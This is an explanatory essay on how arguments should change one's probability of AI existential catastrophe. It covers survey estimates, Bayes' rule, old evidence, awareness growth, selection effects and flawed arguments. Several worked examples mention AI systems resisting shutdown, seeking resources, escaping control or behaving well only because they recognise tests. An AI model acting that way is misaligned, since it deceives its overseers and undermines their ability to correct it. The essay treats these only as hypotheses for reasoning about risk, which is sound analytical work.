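# How arguments should change a probability of AI existential catastrophe under deep uncertainty

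## What a probability of AI catastrophe states and how evidence changes it

The probability of an AI existential catastrophe, informally called P(doom), is a person's estimate of the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. AI researchers have given such estimates for years, and the estimates reached the general press in September 2026. That month Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the two companies were racing to build systems they cannot fully control. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), then wrote that he thought extinction within the next decade was more than 10% likely, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

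A reader who meets a figure like that, or the arguments behind it, usually has a view already, perhaps a vague one. It is hard to say how far the arguments should change that view, because no AI catastrophe of this kind has happened, so there are no past cases to count, and people who know the technology well disagree. Probability theory has a rule for revising an estimate, but the rule works only if the estimate has a definite meaning.

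### Credence in an event that can happen only once

A credence is a person's degree of confidence in a claim, expressed as a probability from 0 to 1. Someone with a credence of 0.1 is as confident in the claim as they would be of drawing a red ball at random from an urn in which 10 of the 100 balls are red. This comparison works even for events that can't be repeated. The twenty-first century happens only once, so we can't measure how often AI kills everybody in it, but a person can still say which urn matches their confidence. Betting prices can also express credences for most one-off events. Someone with a credence of 0.1 would consider ten cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. The urn is the better comparison here because nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct.

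A credence depends on who holds it and what they know at the time. Two people can give the same claim different credences without either making an arithmetic error, and a 10% credence isn't proved wrong by whether the event happens. But the rules of probability constrain how one person's credences fit together. Someone who gives extinction a 10% probability must give 90% to its not happening, and at least 10% to "extinction or permanent disempowerment", because that claim includes extinction.

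### Outcome, date and conditions

"My P(doom) is 10%" expresses a credence in a particular claim only once "doom" is defined. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) say the term typically refers to human extinction within this century. For existential risk, they adopt the philosopher Toby Ord's wider definition, "risks that threaten the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", which also covers futures in which people survive but can never escape a drastically worse state. Under this definition, a permanent loss of control to AI systems could count as an existential catastrophe even if it killed nobody.

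The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting panels and tournaments, asks about mass death instead. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, it asked its panel about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Humanity might recover from mass death, and an existential catastrophe need not involve it, so the probability of one cannot be used as the probability of the other.

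The term "AI catastrophe" can cover very different amounts of harm, and its probability depends heavily on the threshold used. The institute's median expert gave 62% to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050, but no more than 5% to the loss of a tenth of humanity by that year, even if AI progresses rapidly. Researchers at MIT used a threshold between these two, counting over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Their 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause such harm by 2030, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*.

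Even a single article can give two different deadlines for the same forecast. Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. The Los Angeles Times kept his wording in the body of its story, but the summary at the top used "this decade". If the yearly risk is constant, 10% over ten years implies only a little over 4% by the end of 2030, so the summary more than doubled the implied risk for that period.

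A stated probability may also be conditional. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives Hubinger's figure alongside two others from people inside the industry. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put extinction at about 50% and named no date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who thinks regulation is likely could accept Williams's figure and still assign extinction a much lower overall probability.

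Growiec and Prettner add a further condition with p(doom|TAI), the probability of extinction given that transformative AI arrives, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. Multiplying a conditional probability of catastrophe by the probability of the condition gives the unconditional probability of catastrophe arising that way. In a survey from April and May 2026, which the institute reported in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave an 80% probability that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, on a demanding definition. Someone who shares that view of AGI's arrival and gives catastrophe a 10% probability if AGI arrives has an unconditional probability of about 8%, leaving aside catastrophes that don't need AGI.

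Small changes of wording may matter too, though their effect is hard to isolate. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% from an audience at Harvard, surveyed before the event began. The question was adapted from a survey of AI researchers, whose mean answer was 16.2%, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" in brackets. But the audience had also chosen to attend, picked from ranges of percentages instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after further AI progress.

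### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Once the claim is fixed, Bayes' rule, named after the eighteenth-century English clergyman Thomas Bayes, gives the change that a piece of evidence calls for. It is easiest to use with odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability of its negation, so a credence of 5% is odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. The rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

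The prior is the credence before the evidence comes in, and the posterior is the credence after taking it into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. With H for the claim and E for the evidence:

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

Suppose a person assigns a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2100, then learns something that is four times as likely if the catastrophe is coming as if it is not. Multiplying the prior odds of 1/19 by four gives 4/19, which converts to a probability of 4/(4 + 19), or about 17%. Multiplying the 5% by four would give 20%, which is close but wrong. The same method would turn 50% into 200%, and a probability can't exceed 100%.

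Evidence affects the probability of catastrophe only through the ratio of how likely the evidence is if a catastrophe lies ahead to how likely it is if none does. News that AI models have improved again is close to certain either way, so by itself it should change the probability very little.

Log odds are the logarithm of the odds, and they turn the multiplication into addition. In base 2, odds of 1 to 19 are about −4.25, and a likelihood ratio of 4 adds 2, which gives −2.25, or 17% again. Independent pieces of evidence add up on this scale. Two pieces are independent if, whether the claim is true or false, one does not make the other more probable. Two columnists who repeat the same argument have therefore not supplied two independent pieces. Log odds also show the size of an update better than percentage points do, because a likelihood ratio of 4 always adds 2, whether it raises a probability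 from 1% to about 4%, from 50% to 80%, or from 90% to about 97%.

A likelihood ratio can come from conditional estimates. Suppose a person gives catastrophe a 10% probability if AI progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and thinks rapid progress has a 25% chance. Their overall probability of catastrophe is then 4%. If they learn that progress is rapid, their probability rises to 10% and their odds go from 1 to 24 to 1 to 9, a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. If they learn that it is slow, their probability falls to 2%. The average of these two results, weighted by their chances, is the original 4%, as Bayes' rule requires.

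### Randomness and ignorance

A person about to toss a fair coin has a credence of 50% in heads, and so does a person who has just tossed it and is covering it with a hand. The first person's uncertainty comes from randomness, because no knowledge within reach would improve on 50%. The second person is uncertain out of ignorance and could settle the question by looking at the coin.

Irving compared his own estimate to a coin toss, as the Czech technology site SMARTmania reported in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Anyone can check a coin's probability by tossing it a thousand times and counting, but a probability of AI catastrophe rests on judgements about claims such as those that Growiec and Prettner build on: that any level of intelligence can go with any final goal, that a system with an open-ended goal will seek resources and protect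 itself, and that training may produce goals other than the ones the developers specified. Each claim is either true or false of the systems people will build, so a person who gives one a probability of 60% is describing the limits of what they know.

Some of the uncertainty comes from chance. The timing of an accident or the result of a close election could decide whether a warning leads to action. But if chance were the main source of uncertainty, well-informed people would give nearly the same probability, as they do for dice, and they don't. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on a panel surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. Across all the survey questions, the experts' own uncertainty and their disagreement with one another each account for roughly half of the variation in the forecasts. Most of the questions concern AI progress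 rather than catastrophe, so the finding bears on risk estimates only indirectly. On the risk itself, *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, as calling 10% "not unreasonable" and adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate".

Unlike randomness, ignorance can be reduced. An argument about how AI systems acquire goals might therefore change a sensible person's credence in a catastrophe, but no argument will change their credence that a fair coin will land heads.

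### How far estimates spread in 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 19 May and 10 June 2026. It asked for the probability of an AI-related catastrophe, on its definition of more than 10% of people dead within five years, in two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI by 2030 can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks. The median expert answered:

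| AI progress | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster AI progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever reach a tenth of humanity, since some expected smaller disasters to force protective measures first. The median expert gave a 15% probability of catastrophe from any cause by 2100 in the rapid scenario. *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) also reports forecasts from the institute's experts that aren't tied to a scenario, 0.3% by 2030 and 2% by 2050. These fall between the figures in the two rows.

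AI Impacts, a research group that has polled AI researchers four times since 2016, asks about a broader outcome and sets no date. Its general question is how likely further progress in AI is to lead to human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The latest poll was in December 2024, and the results came out in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio. Across three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

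*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reported a median of 5% from the previous round, which surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The median doubled to 10% in the latest round, but each round draws a fresh sample, so the increase does not show that individual researchers changed their minds. About 10% of those invited to the latest round replied, and researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts takes researchers' addresses. The latest median does not conflict with the lower figures from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, because only one of the two surveys counts permanent disempowerment and only one sets a deadline.

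Individual estimates vary much more than medians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates from below 0.01%, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, and notes that the meaning of "doom" varies among them. Yampolskiy's odds are about ten million times LeCun's. If both men meant the same event, a person would need about twelve independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, to move from LeCun's estimate to Yampolskiy's.

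AI models' estimates vary far less than researchers' do. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put AI Impacts' general question to 241 language models and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. For the researchers polled in 2023, the middle 90% ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk warns that the models' answers probably echo their training data, including published polls, and 18% of their explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. The models' agreement therefore adds little evidence beyond the polls. Their estimates also vary with the question. Harford reports that models in the Forecasting Research Institute's automated forecasting project put the chance of AI killing around a billion people by 2050 below 5%.

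### Why the update is hard

Using Bayes' rule to calculate how much a probability should change requires a likelihood ratio. For a medical test, doctors can get one by counting how often the test comes back positive in sick people and in healthy people. But somebody could have written down the argument for AI catastrophe whether or not a catastrophe is coming, so it is unclear what it would mean for the argument to be four times as probable in a world where catastrophe is coming as in a world where it isn't.

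"No catastrophe" also covers several different futures: AI might stall, developers might learn to control it, or governments might halt it in time. The denominator of the ratio is the probability of the evidence if there is no catastrophe, and evidence that fits one of these futures badly may fit another well. A person therefore has to divide their credence among them before the ratio has a definite value, and has to do the same for the different ways a catastrophe could happen.

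Finally, nobody can score the forecast in time to learn from it. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who pioneered the study of forecasting accuracy, usually deals with vague predictions by tying each one to something measurable, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford points out that waiting is of little use when the prediction is that all humans will die. He thinks forecasters might learn something about larger AI disasters from smaller ones, which can be observed sooner. It is uncertain how much a good record of forecasting smaller disasters should increase trust in a forecast for 2100.

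## How an argument can count as evidence

A person can read an argument for AI catastrophe without learning any new facts. They may already know that developers train AI systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, that training sometimes produces behaviour nobody wanted, and that companies are competing to build more capable systems. The argument connects these facts to a conclusion. Many readers then change their credence, which seems reasonable. But under Bayes' rule, a credence should change only in response to evidence, and it isn't obvious what evidence these readers gained.

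### The ideal reasoner and the old fact

Under the rules of probability, a claim is at least as probable as anything that implies it. So if an argument's premises together imply its conclusion, a person whose credences obey the rules already gives the conclusion at least the probability they give to the premises all being true. Showing them the argument doesn't change their credences. An ideal Bayesian reasoner has worked out everything that follows from its beliefs, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

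An ideal Bayesian must be at least as sure of everything a claim implies as of the claim itself. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) shows how demanding this is. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is a 7, because every claim implies every truth of mathematics. An ideal Bayesian must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Real people are unsure of the digit, but they can find it by calculating, without observing anything. They can't calculate which side of a coin is facing up under somebody's hand. A reader of an argument about AI is usually uncertain in both ways, because they lack facts about future systems and haven't worked out what the facts they do have imply.

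The philosopher Clark Glymour argued in 1980 that Bayesian reasoning has a related difficulty with ordinary science. The point of Mercury's orbit nearest the Sun drifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. Astronomers had known this for more than half a century when Einstein found, in 1915, that general relativity accounts for it, and physicists took the drift as strong support for the new theory. Bayes' rule seems to give it no weight. With H for the theory and E for the drift, everybody was already certain of E, so P(E) and P(E | H) are both 1, and:

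P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E) = P(H)

Philosophers call this the problem of old evidence. Someone reading an argument that AI may cause a catastrophe is in a similar position to the physicists of 1915, who already knew the facts and had just seen how they fit together.

### Learning that a hypothesis explains a known fact

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, traces the problem to the assumption of logical omniscience. Einstein learned in 1915 that H implies E, which he had not known when he formulated the theory. Garber treats "H implies E" as a separate claim, X, and lets a person give it a probability below 1 even when it is true. The person can then learn X and update on it in the usual way. Garber proves that someone can consistently be certain of E and still become more confident of H on learning X, but he does not establish when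 learning X ought to have that effect. He also points out that a theory built to fit a fact gains no support from fitting it, because its author allowed for the fit from the start.

Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, give conditions under which learning X raises the probability of H. They read X as the weaker claim that H adequately explains E, and consider whether H's best rival explains E too. H must be more probable if it alone explains E than if only the rival does, or if neither does. If both explain E, H must be more probable than if only the rival does, and at least as probable as if neither does. Eva and Hartmann (2019), in *On the Origins of Old Evidence*, find these conditions plausible but incomplete. None of them compares the case in which H alone explains E with the case in which both theories do, so a person could satisfy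 them all and still lose confidence in H on learning that only H explains E. On their own account, old evidence confirms a hypothesis when people become more confident that nothing else can explain that evidence. By that standard, competition between AI companies adds little support for the catastrophe hypothesis, because people would expect companies to compete even if AI turned out to be safe.

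In *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence* (2014), Sprenger uses the credences of an imagined scientist who understands the theories but doesn't know the full record of observations, so the old evidence E can have a probability below 1. He assumes that if a hypothesis H is false, learning that H would have explained E doesn't change the probability of E. For example, if Steven has cancelled his ski trip, his remark that he would have bought a winter jacket for it gives no reason to expect him to buy one. From this and two other conditions, Sprenger proves that learning that H would have explained E raises the probability of H. He adds that the increase is larger when this explanatory link is more surprising.

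Suppose a person who knows E gives H a probability of 5%. Setting aside their knowledge of E, they would give E a probability of 100% if H is true and explains it, and 40% if H is true but doesn't explain it. They give the explanation a 50% chance of holding, whether or not H is true. Learning that it holds multiplies the odds of H by 1/(0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4), or about 1.4, which raises the probability from 5% to 7%. If they had given the explanation only a 10% chance, the multiplier would be about 2.2, and the probability would rise to 10%. If they had already been certain of the explanation, the multiplier would be 1, and the probability would stay at 5%.

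It is less clear whether these results cover explanations that make a fact only probable, as most explanations in arguments about AI do. Kinney (2017), in *Inductive explanation and Garber–Style solutions to the problem of old evidence*, imagines doctors who know that a patient has lung cancer and then learn that smoking explains lung cancer. If they already knew how often smokers and non-smokers get the disease, those frequencies had already determined how likely the patient is to smoke, so the explanation adds nothing. If they didn't know the frequencies, the frequencies are new evidence, and the problem of old evidence doesn't arise. Kinney also imagines a warehouse that burns down the only time anyone stores two particular materials together, after which chemists propose a theory that makes the fire likely but not certain. There are no frequencies for that case, but Kinney argues that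 there is also no independent reason to accept Hartmann and Fitelson's conditions for it. Arguments about AI catastrophe resemble the warehouse case more than the lung cancer case, so the theorems give limited support for raising one's credence after seeing how known facts fit together.

Howson (2017), in *Putting on the Garber Style?*, rejects this family of repairs. Einstein and other physicists took Mercury's orbit itself as the confirming evidence. Discovering that relativity implies the orbit raised their confidence, but a drug might do that too without being evidence. Howson thinks the likelihood ratio should compare how probable each theory makes the orbit, whether or not anyone has already observed it. Relativity implies the orbit and its only rival made it extremely improbable, so the ratio is very large. On this view, a good argument about AI draws attention to a ratio that the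 reader should have used all along. But no theory of AI catastrophe makes exact predictions as physical theories do, so two careful people may disagree about the ratio.

### Learning the premises

Many arguments give readers new information, because the readers did not already accept the premises. Eva and Hartmann (2018), in *Bayesian Argumentation and the Value of Logical Validity*, treat arguing as a way of giving people evidence for premises. In their account, the listener changes their credences only as much as needed to fit what they have learned about the premises. The argument's strength depends on how much this raises the probability of the conclusion.

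Suppose a person gives a 50% probability to the premise that advanced AI systems will have goals their developers did not intend. They put the probability of catastrophe at 8% if the premise is true and 2% if it is false, which makes 5% overall. An argument then leads them to raise the probability of the premise to 60%, and the probability of catastrophe given the premise to 12%. Their overall probability of catastrophe rises to 0.6 × 12% + 0.4 × 2% = 8%. The same argument would change the overall probability less for someone who distrusted its source, and not at all for someone who had already accepted the new figures.

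This account leaves open how much the argument should have raised the probability of the premises. A rise in probability is also a doubtful measure of an argument's merit. Tod (2026), in *Defending Classical Logic against Bayesian Measures of Argument Strength*, discusses the circular argument "Lia is smart, so Lia is smart", which is valid but not strong. Someone who learns the premise from a reliable source will become more confident of the conclusion, since the two are the same claim. A measure based only on this rise would therefore rate the argument highly.

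### Reasoning with limited computation

A reader who accepts all of an argument's premises may still have to work out what follows from them. Garrabrant and colleagues developed a theory of this kind of reasoning, called logical induction. An algorithm assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and revises these probabilities while a slow process of proof turns up theorems. The theory treats each probability as the market price of a share that pays a dollar if the statement is true, so a probability of 50% corresponds to a price of 50 cents. The algorithm is a logical inductor if no trader with a reasonably fast program and a limited tolerance for losses can make unlimited profits at those prices.

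Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm meeting this one requirement gives sensible probabilities to claims it has not yet proved. If there is no quick way to work out distant digits of π, for example, the algorithm learns to give each of them about a 10% probability of being a 7. Further reasoning can then change that probability, so the theory explains how a person can learn something from an argument without observing anything.

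The algorithm is no practical help in assessing a particular argument. Its inventors call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", because it uses computing power inefficiently, doesn't select which questions to work on, and has guarantees that hold only in the long run. It also needs statements in a formal language, and nobody has translated "AI systems will escape human control" into one. Even in mathematics, it can be hard to say how much a new result should change a probability. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between prime numbers, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which says that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two. They wrote their paper partly because probability theory gave them no way to work out how much to raise it.

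### Possibilities the reader had never considered

Some arguments raise a possibility the reader had never thought of. Philosophers and economists call this awareness growth. Bayes' rule can't handle it directly, because the new possibility had no prior probability to revise. One remedy is to give some probability from the start to a catch-all hypothesis, "something I haven't thought of". When an argument describes a new possibility, the reader moves some of the catch-all's probability to it.

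Suppose a person has considered two kinds of AI catastrophe, one in which an AI system seizes power and one in which people use AI as a weapon. They then read an argument that people might gradually hand decisions over to AI systems until they could no longer take those decisions back. They assign this scenario a probability of 3%.

| What AI leads to by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe, in a way the person can describe | 80% | 80% |
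| An AI system seizes power | 4% | 4% |
| People use AI as a weapon | 1% | 1% |
| People gradually lose control | not considered | 3% |
| Something else | 15% | 12% |

The probability this person gives to catastrophes they can name has risen from 5% to 8%. Whether their P(doom) has also risen depends on how they had been counting the 15% in the catch-all. If they had left it out, P(doom) has risen by three points. If they had already assumed that a fifth of the catch-all would be catastrophic, and the argument only describes that fifth, P(doom) was already 8% and has not changed. An argument can also describe a way of keeping AI safe that the person had never considered, in which case probability moves from the catch-all to a good outcome.

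In *"Reverse Bayesianism"* (2013), Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed that when a person becomes aware of a new possibility, the relative probabilities of the old ones should stay the same. In the table, "an AI system seizes power" is four times as probable as "people use AI as a weapon" both before and after. A person without a catch-all would follow this rule by scaling down all their old probabilities in the same proportion. The rule does not determine how much probability the new possibility gets, so the 3% in the example is still the person's own judgement.

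Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson argue in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* (2021) that even the relative probabilities need not stay the same. In one example, a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late, and he concludes that they are having an affair. Then somebody suggests they may be planning his surprise birthday party. The suggestion makes an affair less probable relative to an ordinary friendship, although he had already considered both.

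An argument can change how strongly test results support a conclusion about an AI system's goals. Suppose a person starts at even odds on whether a system has the goals its developers intended. They think it has a 90% chance of behaving well in tests if it has those goals and a 10% chance if it doesn't. It behaves well, and they become 90% confident that it has the intended goals. They then read an argument that a system with other goals might behave well because it recognises the tests. If they now raise the 10% to 30%, the same test results support odds of only 3 to 1, and their confidence falls to 75%.

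A defender of Karni and Vierø's rule could apply it to the original even odds and then take the test results into account again. But this requires the person to know what they would have believed without evidence they already have. An earlier proposal by Howson had the same requirement, and Eva and Hartmann quote the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection to it. Eells pointed out that there may be no definite answer to what the person would have believed, and that in some cases knowing the evidence may have saved the person's life, so without it they would be dead.

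### The quality of the case as evidence

A reader can avoid many of these difficulties by treating their encounter with the argument as the evidence. They have learned an ordinary fact, that somebody has made a case this good. They can then ask how likely they would be to encounter a case this good if its conclusion were true, and how likely if it were false.

Suppose a reader thinks a case this convincing has a 0.9 probability of appearing if an AI catastrophe is coming and 0.6 if it isn't. The 0.6 is high because clever people can often argue well for false conclusions, and an argument may contain an error that its readers miss. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.6 = 1.5, which raises a credence of 5% to about 7%. On the same numbers, a reader who looks for a good case has a 0.1 probability of finding only a poor one if catastrophe is coming and 0.4 if it isn't. That ratio is 0.25, which lowers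 5% to about 1.3%. A poor case counts against the conclusion only because this reader expected a better one if the conclusion were true. Someone who thinks the danger would be hard to demonstrate even if it were real should lower their credence less.

The ratio also depends on how the argument reached the reader. Suppose a single attempt to argue for catastrophe would produce a convincing case with a probability of 30% if catastrophe is coming and 10% if it isn't. A reader who picks one attempt at random and finds it convincing has a ratio of 3. But arguments don't usually reach people at random. Writers try many lines of thought and publish the ones that work, and readers pass on the ones that impressed them. If there were several independent attempts and the reader hears only that at least one succeeded, the ratio shrinks:

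| Attempts | At least one convincing case, if catastrophe is coming | If it isn't | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3 | 14% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 7% |
| 30 | over 99% | 96% | 1.04 | 5.2% |

With 30 attempts, somebody was almost bound to find a convincing argument whether or not its conclusion was true. Knowing how many attempts failed also affects how much the argument should count. If exactly one of ten attempts succeeded, the likelihood ratio is about 0.3, so a reader who knew the whole record would lower their credence, even though the same argument would have raised it if they had come across it at random. If three of ten succeeded, the ratio is about 4.7.

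Selection also affects reassuring arguments. A company that sells AI systems has an interest in spreading reasons to think they are safe, just as a campaign against AI has an interest in spreading reasons to fear them. But a collection of arguments can be one-sided without anyone having filtered it. Most of the evidence on smoking and cancer points one way because smoking causes cancer. To correct for selection, a reader has to find out how people looked for the arguments and what happened to the ones that failed.

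Two arguments that depend on the same premise provide less evidence than they appear to. One might be that AI systems will resist being switched off, and another that they will gather resources. If both depend on the premise that the systems will have long-term goals, a good objection to that premise weakens both. Multiplying the arguments' likelihood ratios is right only if the arguments are independent. In that case, two ratios of 1.5 combine to 2.25, which raises a probability of 5% to nearly 11%. If each argument only makes the shared premise more credible, the second adds nothing after the first, and the probability should stay at about 7%. In general, the second argument's ratio depends on how likely it was to be convincing *given that the first one was*. If that likelihood is 96% when catastrophe is coming and 80% when it isn't, the second argument's ratio is 1.2, and the two arguments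 together raise 5% to just under 9%.

A reader who checks each step of an argument can make a similar mistake. If the argument convinces them only because its steps hold up, they should not raise their credence once because the steps hold up and again because they were convinced.

### The size of the update a strong conclusion requires

Suppose someone thinks a new technology has a 0.1% chance of causing human extinction before they know anything more about it, and raises this to 10% after hearing the arguments about AI. Their odds have risen from 1 to 999 to 1 to 9, which is a factor of 111, or about two units in base-10 logarithms. Going from 10% to 50% would take about one more unit, as would going from 50% to 90%. Most of the evidence needed to get from 0.1% to 50% is therefore needed just to reach 10%. If two people start at the same probability and end up at 10% and 50%, they agree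 about more of the evidence than you would think from their final figures.

Going from a 0.1% to a 10% probability of catastrophe means multiplying the odds by about 111, which is a large change to base on arguments alone. It would take twelve independent arguments with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each. For a single argument to justify the change, a reader with a 90% chance of meeting one that good if catastrophe were coming must have less than a 1% chance of meeting one if it weren't. Few people who have followed a long public controversy would claim that good arguments for false conclusions are that rare. Someone who makes this change is probably relying on their own assessment of the premises, facts they learned along the way, or other people's judgement, as well as on how convincing the argument seemed.

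The prior matters as much as the arguments. None of the many technologies people have introduced has wiped them out, which favours a low prior. But a person who classes advanced AI with the arrival of a more capable species, and considers what happened to other animals when humans arrived, might start at 5%. They would need to multiply their odds by only about 2.1 to reach 10%. Two people can therefore agree on the strength of every argument and still reach very different probabilities because they class advanced AI differently.

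### Refusing to update on arguments one cannot check

*Epistemic Learned Helplessness* (2013), an essay by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, gives a reason for not updating on arguments at all. Alexander describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history and claimed that Venus had passed close to the Earth as a comet. The books convinced him, the rebuttals then made him embarrassed to have believed them, and the replies to the rebuttals convinced him again. He concluded that a skilled writer could persuade him of almost anything in a subject he didn't know well, so in ancient history he chose to believe the professors. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones do, the likelihood ratio of a convincing argument is 1, and he should keep his prior.

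The case for refusing to update on an argument is strongest when the argument is long, the reader can't check its steps, and nothing will correct the reader's mistakes. Arguments about AI catastrophe often meet all three conditions. Experiments can show whether such arguments persuade people, but if any good writer can persuade a reader, whether or not the conclusion is true, then the reader's finding an argument persuasive is no evidence for its conclusion.

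However, a blanket refusal also shuts out the sound arguments. Alexander accepts this and is glad that some people don't share his attitude, since only they can discover that something everybody believes is wrong. The refusal is also correct only if the ratio is exactly 1. Suppose a reader finds 90% of the arguments for true conclusions convincing, and 80% of those for false ones. Their judgement is poor, but the ratio is still 1.125, so one convincing argument should move them from 5% to about 5.6%. Ignoring one such argument makes little difference, but ten, if they really were independent, should move them from 5% to nearly 15%, and a reader who ignored each of them would stay at 5%.

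Keeping one's prior isn't neutral either. Most people's first credence in an AI catastrophe came from films, news stories or friends, and they checked those sources no more carefully than the argument they now refuse to accept. Alexander could defer to professors on ancient history because they largely agreed. AI researchers disagree, so a reader who defers to them still has to decide which ones to believe, and may have to weigh their arguments to do it.

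## Arguments with many steps and arguments that may be wrong

Even an argument worth taking seriously may contain an unnoticed mistake, and it may need several uncertain premises to be true at once. Simple arithmetic can account for both problems when a reader decides how much to believe the conclusion, but the numbers that go into it are easy to get wrong.

### The chance that an argument is flawed

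Suppose a scientific report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, advise readers not to adopt that figure, because it holds only if the report's argument is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for the claim that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The term P(X | not A) is the probability the reader would give the catastrophe if they learned that the argument was flawed. In the example, this probability is one in a thousand, and the argument looks solid but also has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. Multiplying the two gives one in a million. The report's own estimate adds only about one in a billion, so the reader's probability should be about a thousand times the report's. The same reasoning applies to an argument that a catastrophe is impossible, since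 that argument may also be wrong.

A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is generous. Ord and colleagues cite an analysis of biomedical papers which estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also leave many flawed papers standing. To estimate the chance of a flaw in a particular argument, they look separately at its background theory (T), the model that applies the theory to the case (M) and the calculations (C):

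P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

To work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, builds a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies, and then calculates. Even the calculation can fail, as it did in 1999 when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

Most arguments about AI catastrophe involve little calculation, so doubts about them mainly concern the theory and the model. The theory of gravity has passed centuries of tests, but nobody has been able to test a theory of what AI systems more capable than people would try to do. A reader may reasonably think that an argument relying on such a theory has far more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed.

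Doubt about an argument moves the reader's probability towards their fallback, the probability they would hold if the argument were unsound. Doubt therefore raises the probability when the argument's conclusion is one in a billion, because almost any fallback is higher, and lowers it when the conclusion is close to certainty. A reader who thinks an argument is probably wrong can still end up well above their fallback. If an argument puts AI catastrophe at 50%, and a reader gives it a 20% chance of being sound and has a fallback of 1%, their probability is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 1% = 10.8%.

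The choice of fallback matters a lot, especially for reassuring arguments. The table compares this alarming argument with a reassuring one that implies a 0.1% probability of catastrophe and has an 80% chance of being sound.

| Fallback | After the alarming argument | After the reassuring argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.8% | 0.3% |
| 5% | 14% | 1.1% |
| 10% | 18% | 2.1% |
| 20% | 26% | 4.1% |

The reader trusts the reassuring argument four times as much as the alarming one, but nearly all of the remaining probability of catastrophe comes from the fallback. Studying the reassuring argument more closely won't help the reader much in choosing between 0.3% and 4%, unless they become much more confident that it is sound.

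If a flawed argument gives no information either way, the reader should return to the credence they had before hearing it rather than drop to zero. Even if an argument that AI systems will seize power is flawed, people might still use AI as a weapon.

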